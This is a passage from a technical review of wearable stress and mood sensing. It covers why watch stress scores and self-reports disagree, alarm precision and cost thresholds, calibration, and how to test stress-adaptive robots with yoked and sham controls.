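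Individual correlations varied widely, from 0.14 to 0.60 for valence. They are probably a little too high, because the researchers split the days at random and kept the number of features that gave the best correlation. Several participants also said they sometimes judged their mental arousal by how physically active they had been, and physical activity was the feature that most often helped predict arousal. The arousal predictions may therefore partly reflect physical activity, which the ring measured, rather than mental arousal.

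*Personalized modeling of stress and blood pressure reactivity using mobile health data* reports the highest figure, from a study of 20 adults with high blood pressure who each took part for about four weeks. Personal models predicted reported stress from wearable signals and blood pressure with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.641 for a single model for all participants. Before relying on an advantage that large, a buyer would want to see the same models, unchanged, keep it in a later month.

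### Why the watch and the wearer disagree

Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?*, a news item about the Siepe study, says the answer "may often be wrong". Siepe and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself, where they write that the mismatch does not show that the score is incorrect and could have at least four causes.

Poor sensors can't be the main cause of false alarms, because Uendes and colleagues had an excellent signal and still got many. Reducing their ECG from 1,000 to 125 samples a second made almost no difference. An optical sensor on a moving wrist certainly loses heartbeats, though, and wearing an ECG at the same time would show how many.

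A poor algorithm is a more plausible explanation. Garmin does not publish its method in enough detail for anyone to reproduce it. Siepe and colleagues found that about 57 percent of all stress scores were in the "resting" band from 0 to 25, with an abrupt break in the distribution at 25. They speculate that the company may want to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed. Sleep could explain why so many scores are low, but not the break. Rosenbach and colleagues found that heart rate did better than the score, which also suggests that the calculation discards useful information. A direct test would be to run an open algorithm on the same raw heartbeat data and check whether its output agrees better with the reports than Garmin's score does.

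Self-report has its own faults. Siepe and colleagues used a single question about stress, and the average answer was only 2.4 out of 7, which leaves little variation for any sensor to match. Can, Ekiz and colleagues (2020), in *How Laboratory Experiments Can Be Exploited for Monitoring Stress in the Wild*, found that models trained in the laboratory detected daily-life stress better than models trained on daily-life data. The researchers attribute this to the subjectivity of everyday reports. Laboratory stress may also be stronger and easier to learn from.

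Random error weakens a correlation by a known amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of watch × reliability of report)

The observed correlation for stress is about 0.026. If half of the variation in each measure were random error, the true correlation would be 0.026 / 0.5, or about 0.05. Even if four fifths were error, it would be only 0.13. Random error alone therefore can't explain the lack of a strong average link, although it could obscure a real link in some individuals.

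The remaining possibility is that the watch and the question measure different things. Garmin's *Heart Rate Variability and Stress Level* lists training, sleep, nutrition and general life stress among the influences on the score, so by the company's account a high score need not mean the wearer feels stressed. Siepe and colleagues cite a study in which Garmin stress scores rose after a vaccination even in people who noticed no side effects. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a 2026 review, describes another study in which the score was associated with moderately and highly intense positive moods but not with highly aroused negative ones.

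The examination study found a similar pattern. Students reported more stress and worse mood in the examination week, so their answers did reflect a real event. But they were less physiologically aroused on average, with fewer skin conductance responses and a lower maximum heart rate. From moment to moment, the size of the skin responses rose with stress, but arousal also rose when students were in a good mood. Tutunji and colleagues argue that average arousal fell because examination weeks contain fewer pleasant, exciting moments. In their analysis, however, reduced positive mood explained only about 7 percent of the fall in the size of skin responses.

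The evidence best fits a difference between what the watch measures and what people mean by "stress", made worse by a crude algorithm. A study could settle the matter by having people wear a watch and a chest ECG for several weeks that include known events, such as examinations and holidays. It would keep the raw data and ask several questions each time, about excitement and effort as well as stress. If the watch's readings matched the ECG's, and both rose during pleasant as well as unpleasant excitement, the sensor would be sound but "stress" would be the wrong name for what it measures. If an open algorithm's scores matched people's reports and Garmin's did not, Garmin's calculation would be at fault.

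### What context adds

Garmin acknowledges on its website, in a passage Gizmodo quotes, that public speaking and running upstairs both make the heart race, but for different reasons.

Movement is the easiest context for sensors to measure. Uendes and colleagues describe an experiment in which 20 people sat, stood and walked. A model using an accelerometer, an ECG and skin conductance detected stress with 80.9 percent accuracy and did substantially worse without the accelerometer. *Beyond EDA*, a 2026 review, describes a system that first identifies the wearer's activity, then uses it to find stretches where movement has probably spoiled the pulse and skin signals. Knowing that someone is seated has limited benefit, though. When Uendes and colleagues trained and tested a model only to distinguish stress from sitting, the AUROC rose from 0.741 to 0.766.

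The watch's score varies a good deal with time of day. In the Siepe study, the model's average effects explained 13 percent of the variation in the score when time of day was included and 0.1 percent when it was not. A fixed threshold would therefore flag people more often in the afternoon than in the morning, even when they felt the same. The higher percentage does not mean that the watch detects stress better.

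Adding a few mood questions to the body signals produced the clearest gain, cutting the error in the examination study by about 6 percentage points, both for personal models and for new students. Questions about lasting traits can help too. Berkemeier and colleagues cite a study of 597 people in which the correlation between predicted and reported stress rose from 0.19 to 0.25 when the model took account of an anxiety questionnaire.

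The evidence that knowing a person's location helps is weaker. Berkemeier and colleagues recorded time at home, at work and elsewhere, but the features that most often helped predict valence were the hour of waking, time spent sitting, and night-to-night variation in sleep, all of which came from the ring. A factory robot's log already records the task, but none of these field studies measured how much such a log would help.

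### How much data goes missing

| Study | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Siepe and colleagues, three months | 33% of stress reports, 42% of stress scores and 46% of sleep durations for the median student |
| Tutunji and colleagues, two weeks | 15% of questionnaires; 73% of the intervals between heartbeats |
| Berkemeier and colleagues, nine months | 12% of daily ratings, 10% of ring data and 17% of phone data |
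| Uendes and colleagues, laboratory | 0.9% of windows excluded |

The first row makes the watch look better than it was, because Siepe and colleagues had already excluded anyone with less than a quarter of the possible data. The stress analysis excluded 39 percent of the 1,193 students they started with. Tutunji and colleagues had so few usable intervals that they used average heart rate instead of HRV. Berkemeier and colleagues did best, but they paid participants monthly, met each of them every four weeks, and let those who delivered enough data keep the ring. An employer who hands out wristbands is likely to see data losses closer to those in the student study.

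*Physician Stress During Electronic Health Record Inbox Work* lists the usual causes of gaps in Garmin data: a loose strap, charging, forgetting to put the watch on, and physical activity. According to *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses*, the algorithm gives no stress value while it detects movement, so that exertion isn't scored as stress. A nurse hurrying between patients or a packer on a busy line would therefore get most of their scores during breaks. Their average for the day could look calm because it leaves out the hard periods of work.

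### The best and worst supported states

Sleep duration is the best-supported inference outside the laboratory, because the sleeper lies still, the state lasts for hours, and the watch estimates a behaviour instead of a feeling. Tiredness comes next, but its link to sensor readings is too weak for a machine to judge how tired a particular person is at a particular moment. A machine can estimate the general mood of a day for some people, if they have supplied months of their own ratings.

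Among the states researchers have tested at this scale, inferences of momentary stress have the weakest support, particularly when the person was not in the model's training data, is standing or walking, or is stressed by other people. Inferences of anger, fear and other named emotions have even less support, because these field studies did not try to detect them. Inferences of cognitive load remain largely untested in ordinary work, since most of the experiments with robots took place under controlled conditions.

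## Turning an uncertain estimate into an action

A weak estimate can still be useful if a wrong response does little harm. A robot arm that slows slightly when the packer is actually calm wastes a few seconds, but one that halts the production line delays everyone. Designers therefore need to know how often alarms will be right in the actual job, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do there.

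### How many alarms are right

Suppose, for illustration, that someone is stressed in 10 percent of half-minutes and that a detector catches 80 percent of those. Its specificity, taken from the heart recordings of Uendes and colleagues, is 0.79 for people who are standing and 0.42 for people who are walking or doing chores.

Out of 1,000 half-minutes, 100 are stressful, and the detector raises 80 correct alarms. If the person is standing, it also flags 21 percent of the other 900, which adds 189 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

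80 / (80 + 189) = 0.30

If the person is vacuuming, the detector flags 58 percent of the 900 cases without stress. That makes 522 false alarms, and only 13 percent of all alarms are correct. This calculation applies Bayes' rule to counts, and the share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common stress is.

| Share of time stressed | Alarms right, standing | Alarms right, chores |
|---|---|---|
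| 5% | 17% | 7% |
| 10% | 30% | 13% |
| 30% | 62% | 37% |
| 46% | 76% | 54% |

The last row uses the share of stress in the laboratory data, which is far higher than most jobs would produce. The real figures could be worse because people did all the stress tasks sitting down, and the detector may catch less than 80 percent of the stress in someone on their feet.

In *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings*, Abdel-Ghaffar, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues (2025) tested a Fitbit stress detector on 87 Google employees during a week of ordinary life. About 47 percent of the minutes it flagged fell within 10 minutes of reported stress, which the researchers counted as correct. They also report 85 percent accuracy, but their figures imply that only about 15 percent of the labelled minutes were stressful, so a program that never raised an alarm would have been about as accurate.

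### What each mistake costs

Let p be the probability that the person is stressed. If the robot slows down, it is wrong only when the person is calm, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If it carries on, the expected cost is p × C(miss). Slowing down is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C(false alarm) < p × C(miss)

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

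If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the robot should slow down when the probability of stress is above 1/5, or 20 percent. After an alarm, that probability is 30 percent for the standing person, so the robot should slow down. It is 13 percent for the person vacuuming, so the robot should carry on despite the same alarm.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a general version of this rule and warns that people often measure costs against different baselines. One public loan dataset assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. A robot designer can make the same mistake by counting the output lost from slowing down only when the person is not stressed, since that output is lost either way.

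To avoid it, count everything from the moment before the decision. Say that slowing down costs 1 in lost output and that stress does 5 units of harm if nothing relieves it. If slowing down removes all the harm, a miss is 4 units worse than the right response, as above. But the response may only partly work, and then the threshold is

threshold = cost of response / (harm × share of harm prevented)

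If slowing down prevents half the harm, the threshold rises to 1 / 2.5, or 0.40, and the robot shouldn't slow down for the standing person either. So a designer can't set the threshold without some idea of how well the response works.

Each response has its own threshold. A slight slow-down that costs 0.2 and prevents 40% of the harm has a threshold of 0.10, so it is worthwhile even for the person vacuuming. Stopping the line might cost 10, which would make its threshold at least 2. Since no probability exceeds 1, no estimate of stress could justify stopping.

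### Whether the output is a probability

These rules work only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often people are stressed. Developers check this by grouping predictions into bands and comparing the average prediction in each band with how often people were stressed. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each band. This error can be zero even for a useless detector, such as one that always gives a probability of 10 percent for a group that is stressed 10 percent of the time.

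The developer also has to correct the output for how common the state is on the job, as with the random forest's score for high arousal. Where 10 percent of moments are stressful, an output of 0.60 that was correct in the laboratory data becomes about 0.17, which is below the robot's threshold. Elkan proves that this correction works if only the frequency of the state has changed. It fails if calm people's signals have changed too, as they do when someone starts vacuuming.

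The Fitbit detector's raw output overstates the chance of stress when fewer than half of minutes are stressful, because its developers gave stressful and calm minutes equal total weight in training. After testing what users preferred, they raised the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.72. In the laboratory data, this increased specificity from 0.71 to 0.90 but cut the share of stressful minutes caught from 75 to 42 percent. Where 15 percent of minutes are stressful, an output of 0.72 means roughly a 30 percent chance of stress, so a threshold set there treats a miss as about twice as bad as a false alarm. Reading 0.72 as a probability would wrongly suggest that the threshold treats a false alarm as 2.6 times as bad as a miss.

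Neural networks are often overconfident. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing the network's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. In a choice between two states, T = 3.5 turns a probability of 0.95 into 0.70. *Matched-Input Estimates Differ in Sign Across Architectures* (2026) reports that large pretrained EEG models needed T values from 3.5 to 9.5, while a smaller network trained for the task needed about 1.03. Scaling largely corrected the probabilities but did not change the large models' weak accuracy.

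The correction also needs data from people like those the system will monitor. In *GRAFT-EEG* (2026), a correction fitted on other datasets reduced the average calibration error from 0.062 to 0.047 across five new ones, but increased it on two of them. A supplier should therefore check calibration at the customer's site, separately for each main activity.

### Delay, averaging and flicker

An estimate from a 30-second window describes the person as they were about 15 seconds earlier, on average. Uendes and colleagues found that a 60-second window raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.741 to 0.759, but the longer window doubles the delay. Either window may be acceptable for adjusting the pace of work, but an awkward handover will be over before the robot responds to it.

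Averaging successive estimates makes them steadier and adds more delay. A common formula is

new average = 0.8 × old average + 0.2 × latest estimate

If the estimate jumps from 0.10 to 0.50 and stays there, the average passes 0.20 at the second update. A single odd reading of 0.50 would raise it only to 0.18.

Another method is to wait for several alarms in a row. The Fitbit software discards any alarm shorter than three minutes and merges alarms less than five minutes apart. Waiting removes only brief errors. If false alarms were independent, the probability of three in a row would be 0.21³, or about 1 percent, for someone standing, and 0.58³, or about 20 percent, during chores. The true figures are probably higher, because vacuuming keeps the heart rate up from one window to the next.

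With a single threshold of 0.20, estimates of 0.18, 0.22, 0.19, 0.21 and 0.18 would make the robot change speed four times. To prevent this, a designer can set a higher threshold for slowing down and a lower one for speeding up again, say 0.25 and 0.15. None of the five estimates would then change the robot's speed. But the robot would also slow down and speed up later than it would with a single threshold, so the gap between the two should be only as wide as the normal jitter in the estimates.

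### When to give no estimate

In the Fitbit study, the pulse signal was too noisy to measure heart rate variability in 38.9 percent of minutes and heart rate in 9.8 percent. In those minutes, the software used a simpler model based on the sensors that still worked. It also left out minutes when the wearer was probably exercising, had water under the electrodes or was wearing the watch loosely. After a minute in which the watch was loose, the software waited five more minutes for the skin signal to settle.

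Signals can pass quality checks and still mislead a model. In *When Clean Signals Are Not Enough*, Farahani, Cao and Rahmani (2026) trained a random forest that averaged 93 percent accuracy on the WESAD stress dataset but missed all 21 of one participant's stress windows. They built a monitor that learns how a person's heart rate, skin conductance and skin temperature normally move together, and withholds the estimate when the pattern looks unfamiliar.

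The monitor withheld 3 of the 21 windows, and the forest missed the other 18. The monitor also reduced false alarms across all participants from 29 to 27. Withholding the same number of windows, but choosing those where the forest was least confident, reduced false alarms to 25. On a second dataset, this simpler method reduced them from 94 to 71, while the monitor reduced them to 92. Designers should try the simpler method first, but neither method protects a person whose stress the model confidently misses.

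To set the cut-off, a developer can rank held-out examples by uncertainty and keep, say, the most certain 80 percent, as *Confidence-Aware Neural Decoding of Overt Speech from EEG* (2025) does. The robot also needs a rule for estimates that miss the cut-off, which it must not treat as signs of calm. A reasonable rule is to hold the current pace briefly, then return gradually to a default pace that would be acceptable without a sensor.

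### From logging to intervening

Responses differ in how easily someone can undo them, and the harder ones need stronger evidence.

| Response | Example | If the estimate was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Record a possible rise in stress | Delete the entry, if nobody has acted on it |
| Ask | "Would you like me to go slower?" | The person says no |
| Offer | Show a button for a short break | The person ignores it |
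| Adjust slightly | Slow the arm by one step | The arm returns to its old pace, but some time is lost |
| Intervene | Take over the task or stop the line | Work has to restart, and the person may have lost their place |

Liu and colleagues, who measured stress during multiple-choice questions, propose survey software that increases its help gradually, though they haven't tested this scheme. The software would record the first sign of difficulty without responding. It would offer a small hint if the signs continued for two or three questions, and more obvious help after four or more. Both would appear between questions to avoid breaking the person's concentration.

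A system can act on an uncertain estimate in ways that do little harm if the estimate is wrong. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, an older program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for them to edit. If it couldn't identify the day, it opened the calendar at the right week. If the user ignored its question, it went away. Horvitz's principle is that a system should do less, but do it correctly, when the user's goal is uncertain.

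### Asking or acting silently

Asking can be better than both acting and doing nothing. Suppose that slowing down costs 1 and fully relieves stress that would do 5 units of harm, that a question costs 0.3, and that people answer correctly. The expected costs are

- do nothing: 5p
- ask, and slow down if the answer is yes: 0.3 + p
- slow down without asking: 1

Asking has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.075 and 0.70, a range that includes both the standing person and the one vacuuming. But the detector would raise about 260 alarms in an eight-hour shift of standing work, and nobody would put up with that many questions. As people tire of them, the loss from each question rises, and once it passes 0.8, asking never has the lowest expected loss.

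A robot can therefore ask occasionally and make small changes without asking in between, within limits the person has agreed to. This suits someone whose hands and attention are busy. The robot should still show that it has changed its pace, so the person can tell a deliberate slow-down from a fault, and provide an easy way to change it back.

When a robot is unsure how a user feels, it should ask about the action rather than the feeling. "Should I go slower?" is easier to answer than "Are you stressed?", and the answer is useful even if the estimate was wrong. The answers can also help recalibrate the detector if the robot sometimes asks at random times. If it asks only after alarms, it will get no answers about the stress it missed.

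### Limits that ignore the estimate

Physical safety can't depend on these estimates, because a collision could happen long before a 30-second estimate changed. Confidence scores don't solve the problem, because they can be inaccurate too. *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (2025) reports that four EEG decoders were right in only 27 to 46 percent of test cases, and that their confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 22 to 41 percentage points.

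The robot's speed should therefore be

speed = the lower of (speed chosen from the estimate, safe speed at this distance)

Separate, non-physiological sensors measure the distance between the person and the robot arm. The arm's speed limit must be safe even for someone who is tired, distracted or frightened, so that an estimate of "calm" can never raise it and a failed chest strap can't remove it. The same applies to force limits and the emergency stop. Even slowing the arm needs checking, because a person who has timed their reach to its usual pace may put a hand where the arm still is.

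### OpenZilo's separate tests

*OpenZilo* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a smart ring for controlling robots, with a microphone and sensors for motion, pulse and skin temperature. The software separates four jobs: collecting the signals, interpreting them as events, deciding what to do, and moving the robot. It timestamps each step, so a researcher can tell whether a failure came from a misread signal, a bad rule or a robot that didn't carry out its command.

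The robot can carry out only a few predefined actions. For body signals, Ding and colleagues propose a PAUSE that keeps the task ready to continue, unlike STOP, which ends it. The robot would pause only after a signal-quality check, using an event definition that researchers had validated separately. It would resume only when the event had cleared and the person had confirmed. Ding and colleagues have not tested this proposal.

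The researchers tested spoken commands and hand gestures with ten members of their laboratory. The software recognised 94.8 percent of 250 spoken commands, but the robot completed the right action for only 90.4 percent. For gestures, the figures were 92.4 and 88.8 percent. A test of recognition alone would have missed 20 failures across the two sets of commands.

Small failure rates also add up over a task. In a longer test, people had to make the robot turn four times and then stop. With speech, 90.5 percent of turns and 94 percent of stops succeeded. If failures were independent, the chance of completing all five would be

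0.905⁴ × 0.94 = 0.63

and people completed 64 percent of the tasks.

The researchers tested the robot's response to medical alerts by sending the alerts by hand. The robot took 11.7 seconds on average to reach the marked spot, and a person nearby took 9.2. These times show how quickly the robot can arrive once it has an alert, but not whether the ring could detect an emergency. A builder can test a stress-sensitive arm the same way before connecting a sensor, by simulating alarms, including false and missing ones.

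A separate trial is needed to test whether the machine's response leaves people better off. For PAUSE, Ding and colleagues suggest measuring wrong interruptions, missed events, the length of each pause, the effort of getting back to work, and whether people finish the task.

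## Testing whether the machine's response helps

Packers may report less stress when a robot arm slows down in response to their heartbeat than when it always runs at full speed, even if the sensor contributes nothing. A slower robot may be calmer to work beside no matter when it slows down. In *Relationship between acceptance of collaborative robots and stress* (2024), 25 people did an assembly task with an industrial robot at a low and a high speed. No sensor controlled the robot, so any difference came from the speed alone. At the high speed, people believed they could be more productive but experienced a higher workload.

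### The same changes at the wrong times

To find out whether sensing helps, researchers need a control robot that makes the same changes at times unrelated to the person's state. One way is yoking, in which software records every change of speed in one person's session and replays it to someone else. The second person gets the same number of slow-downs, with the same size and length, but their timing was based on the first person's heart activity. A sham control is similar, but the robot responds to a recorded or invented signal.

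With a fixed-speed robot as a third condition, researchers can split the total benefit in two:

total benefit = (fixed − yoked) + (yoked − adaptive)

Each term is the average stress in that condition. If people rate their stress at 5.0 with the fixed robot, 4.2 with the yoked one and 4.0 with the adaptive one, slowing down now and then accounts for 0.8 of the improvement. Good timing, the only part that justifies a sensor, accounts for the other 0.2. The fixed condition matters because badly timed changes can annoy people. If the averages were instead 5.0, 5.5 and 5.0, the adaptive robot would cause less stress than the yoked one but no less than a robot that never changes speed.

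If everyone finds the same step of the task stressful, the replayed slow-downs will also arrive at about the right moment for the second person. Changing the order of the steps between sessions prevents this. The robot's safety limits must keep working during a replay so that a recording cannot make the arm move fast near someone's hand.

A tempting shortcut is to check whether the person's signal falls after the robot responds. But the robot responds when the signal is unusually high, and unusually high readings tend to be followed by lower ones anyway. In the simplest case,

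expected next reading = r × current reading

where both readings are in standard deviations from the person's average, and r is the correlation between successive readings. If r is 0.6 and the robot acts at 2 standard deviations above average, the next reading will be 1.2 on average, even if the response has no effect.

### Comfort and workload

In *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots*, Hostettler, Mayer and colleagues (2024) had 16 people at a Swiss university assemble Lego models beside a robot arm. The arm moved at 30, 50, 80 or 100 percent of full speed, depending on how close the person was, and changed its path to avoid anyone who came within 40 centimetres. An eye tracker recorded pupil size as a sign of workload.

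This robot responded only to distance, although the paper's abstract describes robots that "read" people's cognitive states. The researchers kept pupil size out of the control software so that they could study it separately from distance. They had also considered heart rate variability from a watch, but rejected it because it took one to two minutes to recover after stress.

The table compares the adaptive robot with one that always moved at full speed. Cohen's d is the average of each person's difference between the two conditions, divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

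| Measure | Adaptive | Full speed | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire (lower is better) | 8.36 | 9.65 | 0.70 |
| Practical usability (−3 to 3) | 1.33 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Enjoyment and originality (−3 to 3) | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.13, not significant |

Fifteen of the 16 people preferred the adaptive robot. But it ran at only 67 percent of full speed on average, and the researchers didn't test a robot that ran steadily at 67 percent or one that replayed the speed changes from another person's session. The trial therefore can't show that responding to distance helped.

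People's comments also suggest other explanations. Three said the full-speed robot was louder, and another felt safer with the adaptive robot because they knew its programmers intended that. The researchers had explained the adaptation to everyone beforehand and let them try it, so expectations may have influenced the ratings. Hostettler and colleagues argue that novelty can't explain the results, because the ratings for enjoyment and originality barely differed. That reasonably addresses novelty, but someone who had been told that the robot was considerate might still rate it as more supportive and easier to use.

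The pupil measurements add little. Pupil size did not differ clearly between the two robots overall, and people's workload ratings did not predict it. Pupils were smaller with the adaptive robot just after people came within about 20 centimetres of it, but the type of robot explained only about 0.2 percent of the variation in pupil size. The analysis also used nearly 6,000 closely spaced readings from only 16 people, which can make a tiny difference look more certain than it is.

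In *AdaptAI*, Gadhvi, Petkar and colleagues (2025) tested an office assistant on 15 professionals who did arithmetic, typing, web-page coding and data entry. Average reported stress was 2.72 out of 5 with the assistant and 3.16 with an ordinary chatbot that used the same language model (Cohen's d = 0.45).

The assistant had a camera, a microphone and a heart sensor, but the heart signal affected only the tone of its conversation. The tone became more encouraging when heart rate variability was low. A language model used the camera images and a record of the person's activity to decide when to suggest a break or a stretch. To test whether the heart signal helped, the researchers would need to compare the full assistant with one whose tone followed someone else's heart signal.

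People did identical tasks in both conditions, and the paper doesn't mention balancing their order, so practice may have made the second round less stressful. The statistics are also doubtful. The researchers report a test statistic, U, of 1,744, but U can't exceed the product of the two group sizes. With one rating per person in each condition, the maximum would be 15 × 15 = 225. They must have pooled several ratings from each person, which the test wrongly treats as independent.

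### Productivity

Hostettler and colleagues warn that their robot's lower speed could cut productivity by 33 percent. Their experiment didn't measure this loss, because the robot collected the finished model after 35 seconds in both conditions. In the box-packing experiment, people packed fewer boxes with the adaptive arm than with an arm that always ran at its fastest speed. A constant medium speed might have done as well as the adaptive arm, but the experiment didn't test one.

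*Human-Robot Collaboration* (Messeri, Masotti and colleagues, 2021) used a stronger control in a study where a robot set the pace of a shared assembly task. The software treats the work as a game between two imaginary players, one who wants high output and one who wants low stress. Each player either adapts to the other or doesn't, which gives four possible outcomes. The software uses the worker's measured stress and performance to estimate how good each outcome is for each player. It then looks for a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player would gain by changing only their own choice. A learning program rewards or penalises the robot's changes of pace according to their effect on stress and performance.

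Politecnico di Milano's *Cobots*, the laboratory's own account, compares three versions of the robot:

- One adjusted its pace for both productivity and stress.
- One adjusted its pace for productivity alone.
- One followed the pace that the worker set.

Only the first robot achieved both the highest productivity and a significant reduction in stress. The productivity-only robot also changed its pace, so variation in pace alone can't explain the result. It still wasn't a yoked control, because its different aim probably made it speed up more often or by larger amounts. The account doesn't include the number of participants or an effect size, so readers can't tell how large the benefit was.

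Judging a robot by the same stress estimate that it learned to reduce can mislead researchers. If the estimate comes from heart rate, for example, the robot could lower it by giving the worker less lifting to do, even if the worker felt just as rushed. Fant-Male and Pieters (2025), in *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, discuss an experiment in which a robot matched its speed to the worker's. This kept production high and reduced stress as measured by ECG, but they note that stress is subjective, so such measures may miss part of it. A trial should therefore include at least one outcome that the robot doesn't use, such as error counts or ratings from people who don't know which version of the robot they had.

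### Robots that breathe with people

Breathing robots show clearly why a sham control is needed. Wald and colleagues cite robots that sense a person's breathing and try to slow it, some by matching the person's rhythm first. But they also cite a device whose preprogrammed breathing movement reduced stress when people followed it. A robot that senses breathing should therefore have to do better than one that only moves at a slow, preset rhythm.

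Wald and colleagues included a sham condition in their own experiment with a robot arm that moved with the operator's breath. For each of the 26 participants, the arm moved with that person's live breathing in one condition and with recordings of other people's breathing in the sham. The recordings came from four people at rest. The software cut them into 30-second pieces, joined four pieces and played them in a loop.

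People felt more strongly that the arm was part of their body when it followed their own breathing than when it followed recordings. On two questionnaires with seven-point scales, average ratings rose from 2.12 to 2.59 and from 1.80 to 2.16, with a Cohen's d of about 0.6 on both. Even the higher ratings are well below the midpoint of 4, so most people didn't feel that the arm was theirs. There was no clear change in how safe or in control they felt, or in how confident they were with the robot. Fourteen people preferred their own breathing and nine preferred the recordings. If there were no overall preference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 40 percent of the time.

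This is better evidence than a comparison with a motionless arm would be, but the sham was imperfect. The researchers had told people that the arm might respond to their breathing, and 20 of the 26 noticed that it did. The recordings also came from people at rest, whereas the participants were steering the arm, so the two kinds of movement probably differed in more than timing. The study had no third condition in which the arm made no breathing movements, so we can't tell whether a person's own breathing increased the feeling of ownership or a stranger's breathing reduced it.

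### Learning and training

In 2012, Daniel Szafir and Bilge Mutlu had a robot tell a story to 30 people while an EEG headset estimated their engagement. For some listeners, the robot spoke louder or gestured more when the estimate dropped. They remembered 43 percent more of the story than listeners whose robot never used these cues. Szafir and Mutlu also tested a robot that used the cues at random times, which comes close to a yoked control. But the 43 percent is relative to the robot that never used them, so it includes any benefit of a livelier storyteller.

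Earlier work with autistic children concentrated on recognition. In 2008, Changchun Liu, Nilanjan Sarkar and colleagues built a basketball game in which a robot arm moved the hoop. A model trained on a therapist's judgements used body signals to estimate, with 81 percent accuracy, how much each of six children liked the game, and the robot learned to choose the settings each child preferred. This shows that a robot can detect some of what a therapist notices, but not that the children learned anything or benefited afterwards.

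More recent work on physical training has not yet tested the sensor's effect separately from the response's. In *Brain-Robot Interface for Exercise Mimicry* (2025), a robot demonstrates arm exercises for stroke recovery and tries to copy the person when their EEG indicates a command to lift the arm. In the comparison session, it demonstrates the same exercises without copying the person, so any preference for the EEG session may simply reflect that people like being copied. A fairer comparison would be a robot that copies them using a motion sensor, which would also show whether a cheaper sensor is enough.

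### Why games often stop at recognition

Games are convenient for testing adaptation because software can change a level more safely than a robot can change its path. But many researchers never connect recognition to a response. Lopes, Fachada and Fonseca (2025), in *Closing the Loop in Affect-Driven Game Adaptation*, searched for games that estimated a player's state, used the estimate to change the game, and had been tested on people. Of 672 records, 23 qualified. In later screening, the reviewers rejected 45 records for lacking a complete loop or any adaptation, and 20 more for having no human experiments. The search required terms for automatically generated game content, so these numbers don't give a rate for all games.

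Most of the 23 systems relied on records of play, such as where players died. Seven used body signals:

| Game | People tested | What the system aimed to improve or change | Reviewers' grade for the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival horror | 24 | Emotion | Stronger |
| Multiplayer shooter | 24 | Engagement, difficulty | Stronger |
| Platform game | 20, 36 and 132 | Engagement, difficulty | Stronger |
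| First-person shooter | 31 | Emotion, difficulty | Stronger |
| Walking simulator | 24 | Immersion | Moderate |
| Walking simulator in virtual reality | 80 | Emotion | Moderate |
| Arm exercises after a stroke | 11 | Rehabilitation, difficulty | Limited |

The horror game went furthest, using estimates of arousal and valence to change the layout, the sounds, the lighting and other visual effects, and the abilities of both the enemies and the player. In most of the 23 games, the aim was to adjust difficulty, even when the system measured emotion. Lopes and colleagues argue that a game that measures frustration to set the difficulty is not necessarily designed to make the player feel better. Researchers testing such a game need to state whether they are testing how well it sets the difficulty or whether it makes the player feel better.

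Croissant, Schofield and McCall (2023), in *Theories, methodologies, and effects of affect-adaptive games*, reviewed 26 evaluations and judged their methods poor overall. Even an evaluation they graded "stronger" may not have used a sham control, because they accepted a non-adaptive version of the game as a comparison. An adaptive game that often becomes easier could beat a non-adaptive version without any useful sensing.

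Some researchers test their systems on existing data or simulations instead of live participants. *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers* (2024) uses an existing dataset of games played by online crowd workers. Lopes and colleagues mention a system for treating fear of spiders that its developers tested on simulated patients. The simulated robot arm that learned from brain responses to errors also relied on old recordings. Such tests can reveal faults before anyone is exposed to the system. But a recorded person can't react to what the machine does next, so these tests can't show that the response helps.

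### One session with a few students

In the review of adaptive robots by Morandini and colleagues, adaptation improved something, such as speed, comfort or workload, in 21 of 23 experiments. These results seem more encouraging, but they can't count as 21 demonstrations that sensing a psychological state helps. Four experiments had no control group, and the reviewers' quality checklist covers whether there was a control group but not what the control robot did. The review also lists the Lego robot as slowing down for high workload or stress, although that robot responded only to distance.

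The experiments had between 4 and 45 participants, with an average age of 28, and most lasted a single laboratory session. People's reactions can change even within one session. In the Lego experiment, pupils were about 6 percent smaller in the assembly task than in the trial period before it, with both kinds of robot. People may have been getting used to the robot, although the task had also changed. The experiments don't show whether an experienced packer would find an adaptive arm's changes of speed reassuring or irritating after a month. Morandini and colleagues add that researchers have paid little attention to how workers change their own behaviour in response to the robot.

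Small trials are particularly unsuited to yoked controls, because the effect of timing is likely to be smaller than the total effect. When each person tries both versions, the approximate number of people needed is

n = 7.84 / d²

This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting the workload difference in the Lego experiment (d = 0.70) takes n = 16 people. If good timing accounted for a quarter of that difference and people varied as much as before, d would be 0.175 and n would be 256. A trial of 14 people, the average size in the review, can reliably detect only effects of about 0.75 or more, so if a sensing robot did not beat a yoked robot in such a trial, that would not prove that sensing is useless.

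Researchers can get more information from each person by randomising the responses within a session. Each time the detector raises an alarm, the software decides at random whether the robot responds. It also makes the robot respond now and then when there is no alarm. The benefit of timing is then

gain from responding at alarms − gain from responding at other times

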